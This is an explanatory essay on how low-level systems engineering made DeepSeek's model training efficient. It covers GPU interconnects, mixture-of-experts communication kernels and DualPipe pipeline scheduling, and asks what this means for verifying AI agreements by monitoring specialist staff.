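# Low-level systems engineering in small AI labs: what it contributes to training efficiency and what that means for monitoring people

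## Training runs, lean labs and the claim about engineers

Low-level systems engineering means writing and tuning the software that controls how an AI training run uses its chips, memory and network. A training run is the long computation in which a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. The largest developers train on very large numbers of GPUs (graphics processors, now the standard hardware for AI) or similar chips. A lean lab trains models near the frontier with far fewer staff or chips than those developers.

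DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has disclosed more about its methods than any other lean lab. In December 2024 it released a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a GPU that Nvidia made for China under American export controls, and reported that the official training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so the training would have occupied the whole cluster for about 57 days. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

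In that estimate, DeepSeek did not include its earlier research or its ablation experiments, the trial runs in which a lab removes or changes one component to measure what it contributes. The estimate covers only GPU rent, so it also omits wages, including those of the engineers who made the run cheap. The $5.576 million is what it would cost a team to repeat the final run if it already had the code and knew which settings work.

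The scale was still small for its time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, contrasts their cluster with those of companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, which had tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. It attributes the difference partly to "policy and regulatory constraints" and reports that DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand GPUs on a network design that could in theory have connected 16,384. DeepSeek has since trained much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one with 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for V3, and places it roughly three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

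### One training step

A training run repeats the same step many times. Each step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of at most 94.4 million, which takes at least about 350,000 steps.

In the forward pass, the GPUs turn each token of the batch into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and send it through the layers of the network. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, where the layer multiplies an input x by a matrix of parameters W and outputs y = Wx. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text.

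The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each parameter. If g is the gradient with respect to a layer's output y, the GPU needs two more multiplications: Wᵀg, which it passes to the preceding layer, and gxᵀ, which is the gradient for W. Training therefore takes about three matrix multiplications for each one needed to run the finished model. The GPU also has to keep x in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer, or compute it again then.

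The update moves every parameter slightly against its gradient. In the simplest version, W becomes W − ηgxᵀ, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Optimizers used in practice also keep running averages of past gradients. When several copies of the model have each processed part of the batch, the GPUs must first add the copies' gradients so that every copy makes the same change.

Slow arithmetic can lengthen this cycle. GPUs multiply numbers faster when they have fewer bits, and on the H800 an 8-bit format is in theory twice as fast as the 16-bit format that was usual for training. A run that uses more bits than it needs therefore takes more GPU-hours.

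A larger loss comes from waiting for data. A processor can multiply only the numbers that have reached it from its own memory or from another GPU. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a textbook written at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second that delivers a tenth of that because it is busy moving parameters in memory. Moving data between chips can cause the same problem. Once communication takes longer than computation, adding GPUs no longer increases speed proportionally, a state the textbook calls "communication bound".

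GPUs can also sit idle in pipeline parallelism, where a lab splits a model's layers into stages on different GPUs and the later stages have no work until the earlier ones pass on their output. Hardware failures cause idle time too. *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?* (2024), a short note on what engineers in large-scale training commonly know, gives recovery from failures the same weight as fitting the model onto the GPUs and moving data between them. Recovery matters because the GPUs must combine their gradients at every step, so one failed GPU can stall thousands of working ones, and the operators have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

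A run can also fail numerically while every machine is working. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. If the model does not recover, the operators roll back to an earlier copy and lose the steps in between. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks during V3's training. V4's developers, however, encountered repeated spikes, found that rollbacks alone did not prevent more, and traced them to extreme values in one part of the network. One of their two remedies made each step about 20% slower, so they wrote software that turns it on only temporarily after a spike.

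A GPU-hour costs the same whether the GPU is computing, waiting or broken, so the total includes all three. A lab can reduce its GPU-hours by using fewer operations to reach a given model quality, or by getting more operations out of each hour. Low-level systems engineering does the second.

### Chips, servers and the links between them

A GPU consists of many processing units that work in parallel, connected to a block of fast memory. Nvidia calls each unit a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. An H100 has 132 SMs and the newer B200 has 148, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the same textbook. The H800 is closely related to the H100. A program that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices, is called a kernel, and its programmer has to divide the job among the SMs so that none of them sits idle.

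Eight GPUs usually share a server. They exchange data with each other over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, and with other servers over a slower network, which in DeepSeek's case was InfiniBand. Nvidia met the export rules partly by slowing NVLink on the H800 from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Of the 200 available each way, Zhao and colleagues could use about 160. DeepSeek fitted one 400-gigabit network card per GPU to make up for the weakened NVLink. Each card carried 50 gigabytes a second on paper and about 40 in practice, so data still moved about four times as fast within a server as between servers.

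The imbalance extends beyond export-controlled chips. *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (Sul, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares Nvidia's A100 from 2020 with the B200 from 2024. Arithmetic in a 16-bit format became 7.2 times faster and the GPU's own memory 5.1 times faster, but NVLink became only 3 times faster and the connection between servers only twice as fast. On a B200, data arrives from local memory at 8,000 gigabytes a second and from a neighbouring GPU at no more than 900. With each generation, a GPU misses more arithmetic for every second it waits for data, so code that prevents the wait becomes more valuable.

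### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek chose a mixture of experts (MoE), a kind of model that makes the wait worse. In an ordinary, "dense" network, every token uses every parameter. In an MoE model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and each token uses 37 billion of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters. They judge the quality of MoE models to be comparable or better, though this is DeepSeek's assessment of its own work.

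This saving in arithmetic requires more communication between GPUs, and one layer of V3 shows why. The layer can choose among 256 experts. A model of this size does not fit on one server, so DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, four to a GPU. Each GPU also holds a share of the tokens. For each of its tokens, it scores all 256 experts, picks the top eight, and sends the token's vector, about 7,000 numbers, to the GPUs that hold those eight experts. Those GPUs do the experts' multiplications and send the results back to the original GPU, which adds them up.

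If experts were chosen at random, seven out of eight would be in a different server, across the slow link. All 64 GPUs send tokens to one another at the same time, a pattern called all-to-all communication. This happens twice in the layer, once to send the tokens out and once to bring them back, and the backward pass repeats it.

The volumes are large. In a worked example for a model in service, Zhao and colleagues count one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, for nine experts (the eight chosen and one that every token uses). That comes to about 190 kilobytes per token per layer, which takes nearly four microseconds on a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. DeepSeek put the ratio of computation to communication in V3's training at roughly 1:1, so running one after the other would leave the GPU's arithmetic units idle about half the time. Sul and colleagues at Stanford likewise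 found that communication can take nearly half the execution time in such layers.

Experts also have to receive similar numbers of tokens. If one expert receives too many, its GPU falls behind and the others wait for it. DeepSeek addressed this by adding a small bias to each expert's routing score. After every step, the training code lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The older method added a penalty for imbalance to the loss, which makes the model worse if the penalty is too strong.

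### Two kinds of worker

An infrastructure engineer mainly does low-level systems engineering or runs the cluster. A research scientist mainly chooses architectures, data, objectives and experiments. For V3, deciding to have 256 experts and use eight is the scientist's work, as is choosing the training text. The engineer's work includes HAI-LLM, the training framework that DeepSeek's engineers wrote from scratch, and the kernels that carry out the exchange between GPUs.

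The engineer's work is hard because a modern server has many separate resources that must all stay busy together: several types of arithmetic unit on each chip, the memory and its controller, the links, and small processors inside the NVLink switches. Hazy Research's *Loads and Loads of Fluffy Kittens* (2025), from the same Stanford group, warns that the obvious ways of splitting up a workload can saturate one or two of these and leave the rest idle. Much of the necessary knowledge is also hard to look up. Sul and colleagues complain that Nvidia leaves many details of communication between GPUs undocumented or scattered, although they add that writing kernels for this communication is far simpler than it appears with the right abstractions.

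In practice the two jobs overlap. The bias on expert scores is a change to the model made for a hardware reason. Zhao and colleagues credit V3's 8-bit training to "deep collaboration between our infrastructure and algorithm teams", which implies that DeepSeek has two teams and that neither did it alone. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists about 150 contributors under the single heading "Research & Engineering".

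Austin and colleagues describe the same overlap from the scientist's side. They write that a few years earlier, most machine-learning researchers had no need to understand how a model runs on many chips. Now a 20% gain on benchmarks doesn't matter if it lowers hardware efficiency by 20%, and promising architectures fail because nobody makes them fast. Alex Krizhevsky had to write difficult GPU code by hand to speed up his image-recognition networks, but within a couple of years general software libraries had made that unnecessary for everyone else. Austin and colleagues think software may again remove the need for such expertise, but they expect cutting-edge research to keep depending on hardware knowledge in the near future.

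### The claim

Who does this work and how many others could do it matters for arms-control-style agreements on AI. A people-based regime verifies such an agreement through interviews, whistleblowers, declarations and the tracking of specialists. It complements the monitoring of chips, and is practical only if there are few enough key people to track.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a survey of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, starts from the premise that they are few. He calls the skills needed to advance the frontier rare and puts the relevant population plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands. His word for these people is "researchers". The lean labs raise the suspicion that this word points inspectors towards the wrong desk, and the suspicion amounts to a claim in three parts:

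1. Low-level systems engineering explains the efficiency of lean labs.
2. Few people can do it.
3. A people-based regime should therefore watch infrastructure engineers at least as closely as research scientists.

The third part depends on the other two. If most of DeepSeek's saving came from the decision to use a sparse model, the scarce people were the scientists who made that decision, and the engineers made it workable. Even if the saving came from the code, the argument would still fail if the skill spread quickly through published kernels, better libraries or AI systems that write kernels.

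Even if the first two parts of the claim hold, watching engineers could be a poor use of inspectors. Under the kind of agreement that Scher discusses, companies would stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models. Infrastructure engineers could legitimately do that work, which looks much like the forbidden kind. DeepSeek, for example, writes that the same set of kernels supports its architecture experiments, large training runs and service to customers.

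## Custom code for moving data between GPUs

The engineers behind DeepSeek had been writing their own communication code for several years before V3. Their first large cluster trained mostly dense models, whose communication between GPUs is easier to handle than the all-to-all traffic of mixture-of-experts models.

### The Fire-Flyer cluster

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, built in 2021. The firm bought the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot, the standard connection inside a server, and gave each group of eight GPUs one network card of 25 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's own A100 server has nine such cards. By the paper's figures, a Fire-Flyer server multiplied matrices at 83% of the speed of Nvidia's server for 60% of the price. The cluster needed 122 network switches,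 compared with 1,320 for a cluster of Nvidia's servers, and its hardware cost about half as much.

Cheap hardware needed extra software. In each training step the GPUs perform an allreduce, in which they add up their gradients and every GPU receives the total. Nvidia's standard library for this, NCCL, passes the data from GPU to GPU, and on Fire-Flyer it moved only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes a second between servers. With help from engineers at AMD and Nvidia, An and colleagues traced the problem to the servers' AMD processors, which lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and a network card. They wrote a replacement, HFReduce, that avoids this path:

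1. Each GPU copies its gradients into the server's main memory.
2. The CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, adds the eight sets together.
3. The servers exchange their sums over the network and add them up along a tree.
4. The CPU copies the total back to the GPUs.

HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second in the same test. The GPU makes the copies with a separate circuit, the copy engine, so its SMs can keep computing. Training VGG16, an older image-recognition network, took half as long with HFReduce as with the standard method in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning software.

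The engineers also calculated HFReduce's maximum speed. One exchange reads or writes main memory 24 times for each byte of gradient, and the memory handles about 320 gigabytes a second, which limits HFReduce to 13.3 gigabytes a second. Other overheads lower that to about 12, but their tests reached only slightly above 8 because two of the eight GPUs shared one port into the CPU, and the port could not carry both at full speed.

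Some of this knowledge does not transfer from one cluster to the next. Fire-Flyer carried storage and training traffic on the same network. An and colleagues found that adaptive routing, where switches choose a path according to load, spread congestion further, so they used fixed routes. But the developers of DeepSeek's later communication library recommend adaptive routing under all loads.

An and colleagues attribute the software to "several dozen in-house developers", who cost a fraction of what the servers did. That is a small team for a cluster of this size, though its work covered the storage system and the job scheduler as well as the communication code.

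An allreduce is easier on the network than an all-to-all exchange because a server can add its eight sets of gradients together and send only one. The tokens in an all-to-all exchange go to different GPUs, so they can't be added together first. When An and colleagues spread the training of a small MoE model from 40 GPUs to 320, they got 93% of the ideal speed-up, but at 640 GPUs they got only 76%. They designed their next cluster for MoE training and gave every GPU its own network card.

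### How a token reaches its experts in DeepSeek-V3

The H800 cluster had that one-to-one arrangement. It also had the bandwidth imbalance that remained under the export rules, with about 160 usable gigabytes a second over NVLink and a nominal 50 over InfiniBand. DeepSeek wrote its kernels so that each token crosses InfiniBand as few times as possible and travels the rest of the way over NVLink.

The kernel for the outward trip is called dispatch, and the one for the return trip is called combine. With 256 experts on 64 GPUs in eight servers, each server holds 32 experts. A token passes through the layer as follows:

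1. The GPU that holds the token scores all 256 experts. For each server it adds the two highest scores among the experts there, and it keeps the four servers with the highest sums.
2. It picks the eight best experts among the 128 on those four servers.
3. It sends the token's vector once to each chosen server over InfiniBand, always to the GPU in the same position. GPU 3 in one server sends only to GPU 3 in the others.
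4. The receiving GPU forwards the vector over NVLink to whichever of its neighbours hold the chosen experts.
5. After the experts have done their multiplications, their GPUs send the results over NVLink to a GPU that adds them up and returns one sum over InfiniBand. The original GPU adds the sums from the different servers.

The rule about positions follows from the network's layout. Zhao and colleagues describe eight networks, one for each GPU position, so traffic between different positions has to switch networks inside a server anyway.

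The design depends on the ratio between the speeds of the two links. A token's vector has 7,168 numbers, and at one byte each it takes about 0.14 microseconds to arrive over InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes a second. In that time NVLink, at 160 gigabytes a second, can pass on 3.2 copies. A token sent to four servers can therefore reach 4 × 3.2, or about 13, experts without adding network time. V3 uses eight, an average of two per server, so NVLink has spare capacity. DeepSeek compared a practical speed for NVLink with a nominal one for InfiniBand. With the 40 gigabytes a second that Zhao and colleagues count as InfiniBand's effective speed, the ratio is 4 and the limit rises to 16 experts.

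InfiniBand remains the bottleneck. If the GPU sent a separate copy to every expert, the token would cross the network up to eight times. Forwarding reduces this to once per server, so the load depends only on the number of servers a token visits. If the model chose experts at random, they would be on about 5.3 of the eight servers on average, and the limit reduces that to at most four.

### Twenty processors that do no arithmetic

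DeepSeek ran this relay on the H800's own SMs, reserving 20 of the 132 for communication. These SMs post requests to the network card, copy vectors between the network's buffers and the model's, forward them between InfiniBand and NVLink, add up results on the way back and convert between number formats. They also keep track of where each expert's tokens belong in memory.

Most of an SM's value lies in its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, and these sit idle in the 20 SMs that handle communication. DeepSeek gave up about 15% of the chip's arithmetic capacity to keep the data moving. The trade makes sense only because communication would otherwise have taken roughly as long as computation, and because a pipeline schedule called DualPipe lets the other 112 SMs compute at the same time.

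DeepSeek divided the 20 SMs into 10 channels and used warp specialization within them. A warp is a group of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together, and an SM runs many warps at once. Usually all the warps run the same program on different data, but with specialization the programmer gives different warps different jobs. During dispatch, some warps send over InfiniBand, some forward what arrives from InfiniBand to NVLink, and some receive from NVLink. During combine, some send over NVLink, some add up the arriving results and forward the sum to InfiniBand, and some receive from InfiniBand and do the final addition.

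The separation matters because the three jobs run at different speeds. A warp that did all three in turn would leave NVLink idle whenever it waited for the network. The kernels also adjust the number of warps on each job to the load, assigning more warps to forwarding when many tokens arrive at once. DeepSeek reports that 20 SMs were enough to use the full bandwidth of both NVLink and the network.

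The communication kernels can slow down the matrix kernels because all SMs on the chip share one L2 cache, a small, fast store between the SMs and the GPU's main memory. A steady stream of token vectors through that cache can push out data that the matrix kernels are about to need. To limit this, DeepSeek tuned the size of the pieces in which the communication kernels send data and used custom instructions in PTX, the assembly-like language one level below CUDA. It reports that together these changes "significantly" reduced L2 cache use and interference with other SMs.

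### Did DeepSeek bypass CUDA?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions PTX only in that one-sentence remark about the cache. Press coverage gave PTX a larger role. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough bypasses industry-standard CUDA for some functions* credited the efficiency of the whole run to many fine-grained optimizations and the use of PTX, relying on a securities firm's analysis that had circulated on social media. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, went further. In a passage reproduced in *Nvidia's PTX*, he wrote that programming 20 of the 132 SMs to manage communication was "actually impossible to do in CUDA", so the engineers "had to drop down to PTX".

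DeepSeek never claimed to have bypassed CUDA, and it did not attribute any share of its savings to PTX. CUDA and PTX are used together. Nvidia's compiler translates every CUDA program into PTX before producing machine code, and a CUDA programmer can write individual PTX instructions inside an ordinary kernel.

DeepSeek's published code supports this reading. *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the library that contains the communication kernels, requires Nvidia's CUDA compiler. Its documentation lists a setting that turns off "aggressive load/store instructions" in the older kernels, so those kernels must be able to run without them. Users set the number of SMs for communication, which Thompson thought CUDA could not control, through an ordinary function argument.

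The PTX instructions were a refinement to kernels that engineers wrote in CUDA. An experienced CUDA programmer who knows about the special instructions for loading and storing data could insert a few of them. It is harder, and probably takes a rarer skill, to design a relay across two networks that never stalls, shares a chip with other programs and still adds up the right numbers, and this would be just as hard in any language.

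### DeepSeek-V4 and experts in waves

V3's kernels move data alongside the computation. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a single fused kernel, MegaMoE, that does both. The paper divides the work of an MoE layer into four stages: dispatch, a first set of matrix multiplications inside the experts, a second set, and combine. In the simplest arrangement, each stage waits for the previous one to finish. An earlier system, Comet, overlapped dispatch with the first multiplications, and it overlapped the second multiplications with combine.

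MegaMoE splits the experts into waves of a few each, and the GPU starts computing a wave as soon as every expert in it has its tokens. Once the process is under way, the GPU computes one wave while receiving tokens for the next and sending out results from the previous one. Each GPU fetches tokens from the others' memory when it is ready for them. If the sender pushed the data instead, it would then have to notify the receiver, and such notifications are too slow when the pieces are small.

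Overlap can hide communication completely only if the computation takes at least as long. Let C be the chip's peak rate of computation in operations a second, and B the bandwidth of its links in bytes a second. If a job needs V_comp operations and V_comm bytes, the condition is V_comm/B ≤ V_comp/C, or, rearranged:

C/B ≤ V_comp/V_comm

The right-hand side depends on the model. Suppose a token's vector has h numbers and an expert is d numbers wide inside. The expert multiplies by three matrices of size h × d. Each multiplication takes one multiply and one add per entry, 2hd operations, so the three take 6hd. The token travels out at one byte per number and back at two, which makes 3h bytes. Dividing 6hd by 3h gives 2d. The width of the larger V4 model's experts is 3,072, so:

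C/B ≤ 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

With V4, one gigabyte a second of bandwidth is enough to keep communication from delaying a GPU that does about 6.1 trillion operations a second. The length of the token's vector cancels out, so this threshold depends only on the width of the experts. V3's experts were 2,048 wide, which made its threshold 4,096 operations per byte. V4's experts are wider and do more arithmetic for each byte they receive, so its communication is less likely to delay the computation.

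The A100s in the Fire-Flyer cluster would have fallen far short of this condition. An and colleagues measured 220 trillion 16-bit operations a second on each GPU. Dividing by 6,144 gives the bandwidth each would need for V4's experts, 36 gigabytes a second. Eight GPUs shared each 25-gigabyte-a-second network card, so each GPU had about 3 gigabytes a second, less than an eleventh of what it needed. No kernel could have closed that gap. Even a private card for each GPU would have been too slow, though the 50-gigabyte-a-second links that An and colleagues were considering for the next cluster would have been fast enough. This test is rough because chips rarely reach their peak rate, and because it counts a separate delivery for every expert, while forwarding within servers would reduce network traffic.

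DeepSeek reports that MegaMoE made general inference (running a finished model) 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than strong kernels that kept the stages separate, and up to 1.96 times faster where quick responses matter. It tested the scheme on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. These figures do not measure pre-training, the long run that first produces the model, so they cannot be used to calculate savings in its GPU-hours. They are relevant to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. DeepSeek says the gains there are among the largest because the batches are often small and uneven.

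When the arithmetic units, memory and network all run near full load at the same time, the chip may slow itself down to stay within its power limit. DeepSeek lists this as a key constraint on further speed.

### Kernel work and changes to the model

Most of what this code does leaves the model's calculations unchanged. Forwarding over NVLink, adding results before they cross the network, giving warps separate jobs and protecting the cache all deliver the same vectors to the same experts sooner. This is low-level systems engineering in the strict sense, and a team could do it without knowing what the model is for.

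The four-server limit, by contrast, changes which experts a token gets. Suppose one server holds the best expert for a token and 31 poor ones. Its two highest scores may add up to less than those of servers with two fairly good experts each, so the token misses its best match. A research scientist has to judge whether this harms the model. Zhao and colleagues list this routing rule among the techniques they first tested for accuracy on small models, but the loss they quote there, below 0.25%, is for 8-bit arithmetic.

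If experts are chosen at random, forwarding saves more than the limit does. Forwarding cuts the average from eight crossings to 5.3, and the limit removes at least another 1.3, or about 1.7 if the choice among the four servers' experts is random too. The limit also caps the worst case, which matters because the other GPUs have to wait for the slowest one. Neither would have worked well alone. With the limit but no forwarding, the system would still send eight copies, and DeepSeek designed the kernels around the limit, with the original *DeepEP* documentation describing them as built to match V3's routing.

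Scientists also choose how wide each expert is, and their choice affects the engineers. Under the V4 condition, a lab that chooses many narrow experts needs more bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic.

DeepSeek has since removed the limit. In V4 a token may go to experts on any number of servers, and the engineers redesigned how they divide the model among GPUs to keep training efficient. V3's low communication overhead therefore came partly from a modelling compromise that DeepSeek could later drop, and the engineers now do more of the work of keeping communication efficient.

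### Requests for better hardware

DeepSeek does not want to keep writing this code. In V3's report it asked chip makers for a co-processor that would take over the communication from the SMs, and for one interface covering both NVLink and InfiniBand, so that a program could read, write or add data anywhere in the cluster with a simple request. Zhao and colleagues made the list more specific a few months later:

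- network adapters that connect to both kinds of link and can forward data between them
- hardware that copies, broadcasts and adds data, as the SMs now do in software
- a way to remove duplicate copies of a token automatically
- synchronization in hardware, so that software need not check whether data has arrived in order

They cited DeepSeek's own service as evidence that the SMs are unnecessary. Its network cards exchange tokens directly between GPUs without using them.

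In 2026 DeepSeek's engineers also advised chip makers not to add bandwidth once a chip meets the bandwidth condition. They argue that further bandwidth brings diminishing returns and that the space on the chip would be better used for something else. They asked for more power headroom and faster signals between GPUs.

The current version of *DeepEP* uses 4 to 6 SMs for training like V3's, down from 24 in the first version, and is at least as fast. This frees about a seventh of the chip for arithmetic. The library now calculates how many SMs it needs from the model's settings, whereas the first version found the number by trial. For some other transfers it uses no SMs and relies on the network card or, as HFReduce did, on the copy engine.

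Six of the nine people whom DeepSeek lists as the library's authors had also co-written the Fire-Flyer paper, which suggests that a small group carried the experience from one cluster to the next. The developers also had help from Nvidia, whose NCCL team they thank by name, and the current version runs on a part of NCCL that Nvidia maintains. Nvidia has also built its own successor to these kernels, Hybrid-EP, and reports 14% higher training throughput on DeepSeek-V3 than with DeepEP.

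## Scheduling the pipeline so that communication is hidden

DeepSeek-V3's communication kernels save time only if the rest of the GPU can do other work while they run. A layer's experts cannot process tokens that have not arrived, so that work has to come from a different part of the batch. DeepSeek made it available by changing the pipeline schedule, the order in which the GPUs work through the layers and the batch.

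### Idle time in a pipeline

A lab that splits a model's layers into pipeline stages also splits each batch into micro-batches. These move through the stages one after another, forward to compute the loss and then backward to compute the gradients. A chunk is the work one stage does on one micro-batch in one direction.

The table shows three stages handling four micro-batches when every chunk takes one unit of time. F2 is the forward chunk for micro-batch 2, B2 is its backward chunk, and a dash marks idle time.

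| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | F1 | F2 | F3 | – | – | B1 | F4 | B2 | – | B3 | – | B4 |
| Stage 2 | – | F1 | F2 | – | B1 | F3 | B2 | F4 | B3 | – | B4 | – |
| Stage 3 | – | – | F1 | B1 | F2 | B2 | F3 | B3 | F4 | B4 | – | – |

Stage 3 idles until the first micro-batch has passed through the other two stages, and it finishes while they are still passing gradients back. Each stage works for eight units of time and idles for four. Engineers call this idle time a bubble. Its length depends on the number of stages, so with 40 micro-batches each stage would work for 80 units and still idle for four. A lab can't add micro-batches indefinitely, because that requires either a larger batch, which means fewer updates from the same text, or smaller micro-batches, which GPUs process less efficiently.

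### Three schedules and their bubbles

The table shows the one-forward-one-backward (1F1B) schedule, in which a stage alternates between forward and backward chunks as soon as it can. Alternating limits memory use, because a stage can discard a micro-batch's activations (the intermediate results that the backward pass needs) after its backward chunk. Stage 1 in the table never stores more than three sets of activations.

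The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a formula for the bubble. If PP is the number of stages, F the time for a forward chunk and B the time for a backward chunk, it is:

(PP − 1)(F + B)

For the table above, that is 2 × 2 = 4.

A zero-bubble schedule shortens this by splitting the backward pass. The preceding stage is waiting for only one of the two gradients that a backward chunk computes. Nothing needs the other, for the stage's own parameters, until the update at the end of the step, so the stage can postpone it and use it to fill gaps. Let W be the time it takes. In ZB1P, a version that stores no more activations than 1F1B, the bubble is:

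(PP − 1)(F + B − 2W)

DeepSeek credits the split to ZeroBubble, a 2023 schedule by Penghui Qi and colleagues at Sea AI Lab in Singapore.

DualPipe, DeepSeek's own schedule, keeps the split and feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. With 16 stages, the GPUs in position 1 hold the first sixteenth of the layers for the micro-batches travelling one way, and the last sixteenth for those travelling the other way. The GPUs in position 16 hold the same two pieces with the roles reversed. Work reaches the middle from both sides, so the wait at the start is about half as long. DualPipe also runs a forward chunk and a backward chunk at the same time. If FB is the time for such a pair, the bubble is:

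(PP/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W)

We can compare the three schedules using V3's 16 stages and F = 1. The backward pass does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so B = 2 and W = 1. With no communication to hide, running two chunks together takes as long as running them in turn, so FB = 3. The bubbles are then 15 × 3 = 45 units for 1F1B, 15 × 1 = 15 for ZB1P and 7 × 2 = 14 for DualPipe. By this count, DualPipe's bubble is only one unit less than that of ZB1P, which was already public.

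### Hiding the exchange of tokens

The larger benefit comes from pairing the forward chunk of one micro-batch with the backward chunk of another. DeepSeek divides each chunk into four parts: attention (where tokens exchange information), dispatch, the experts' multiplications, and combine. Computation and communication alternate, and within one micro-batch each part has to wait for the one before. Because the paired chunks do not depend on each other, the engineers offset them so that one computes while the other communicates. They also fitted the transfers between stages into this schedule and adjusted by hand how many SMs worked on communication.

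Suppose that exchanging tokens doubles the length of each chunk, in line with DeepSeek's ratio of roughly 1:1, so that F = 2 and B = 4. W stays at 1, because computing a parameter's gradient needs no data from other GPUs. If the pairing hides all the communication, FB is still 3.

| Schedule | Bubble without communication | Bubble with communication | Time per micro-batch once the pipeline is full, with communication |
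|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | 45 | 90 | 6 |
| ZB1P | 15 | 60 | 6 |
| DualPipe | 14 | 28 | 3 |

DualPipe's bubble is 62 units shorter than 1F1B's, but a run gets that saving only once per step. The pairing saves three units on every pair, so with 21 or more pairs per step it saves more than the shorter bubble does. The pairing also helps shorten the bubble, which would be 49 units if FB were 6, as it would be with no overlap.

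These figures somewhat overstate DualPipe's benefit. V3 reserved 20 SMs for communication, and their absence from computation raises FB to about 3.5. The first and last chunks of each step also have no partner to overlap with, so their communication is not hidden. *Introducing Piper* (2026), from researchers at the University of Washington, includes code for a later version of the schedule that requires at least two micro-batches per pipeline position.

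DeepSeek argues that overlapping communication with computation will keep the overhead of the all-to-all exchange near zero as a model grows, provided that the ratio of computation to communication stays constant. Narrower experts would lower that ratio.

### The second copy of the parameters

Feeding the pipeline from both ends requires the cluster to store the parameters twice, because every layer sits in two positions. The extra memory was manageable for V3 because its experts were already spread over 64 GPUs.

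The model's published size shows how much that helped. Each token uses 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, including eight of the 256 experts in a layer. This implies that about 654 billion parameters belong to the experts and 17 billion to everything else. With 16 pipeline stages and 64 GPUs sharing the experts in each, a GPU holds about 0.6 billion expert parameters and 1 billion others. The second copy therefore adds about 1.7 billion parameters per GPU, or 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each, plus memory for their gradients. If each GPU had to hold all the experts in its stage, one copy would take 84 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes an H800 has.

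DualPipe needs little extra memory for activations. With 16 stages, it stores 17 sets, one more than 1F1B. DeepSeek also used the layout to recover some memory. V3 has a small additional module that learns to predict one token further ahead, and this module uses the model's input and output tables. Those tables are at opposite ends of an ordinary pipeline, but DualPipe puts the first and last layers on the same GPUs, so the module and the main model can share them.

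### Avoiding tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism is another way to fit a large model into memory. It splits individual matrices across several GPUs, which each compute part of a multiplication and then combine their results. The GPUs therefore have to communicate in every split layer, whereas pipeline parallelism sends data only at the boundaries between stages.

DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which it calls "costly." Tensor parallelism splits layers across GPUs, which would normally exchange partial results over the H800's slowed NVLink. V3's kernels were already using that link to forward tokens.

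Experts are also poor candidates for splitting. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training library, experts are already narrow, so splitting them leaves pieces too small to compute efficiently and increases the share of time spent on communication. The bandwidth condition that DeepSeek later published can be used to estimate the effect. A V3 expert does 4,096 operations for each byte it receives or sends. If eight GPUs split it, each still receives the whole token and returns a partial result but does only an eighth of the arithmetic, which leaves 512 operations per byte. The Megatron paper recommends generally keeping experts whole and splitting only the attention matrices, which are larger.

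To do without tensor parallelism, DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere. The training code recomputes some intermediate results that take little compute during the backward pass instead of storing them, stores others in 8 bits, and keeps a running average of the parameters in the servers' main memory. DeepSeek also needed enough pipeline stages to spread the layers across its GPUs. The bubble grows with the number of stages, so a good schedule became more valuable.

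### Cutting DualPipe in half

*DualPipe could be better without the Dual* (Qi, Wan et al., 2025) showed that the second copy was unnecessary. It appeared on 27 February 2025, two months after the V3 report and just as DeepSeek was releasing DualPipe's code. In an eight-position DualPipe, positions 1 and 8 hold the same layers and follow the same schedule, as do 2 and 7, and so on. The second half of the pipeline mirrors the first, so engineers can remove it.

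The simplified schedule works as follows:

1. Keep only the first half of the positions.
2. Send every micro-batch down through them for the first half of the layers, then back up through the same GPUs for the second half. The path has the shape of a V.
3. To use the original number of GPUs again, cut the model into twice as many stages with half as many layers each.

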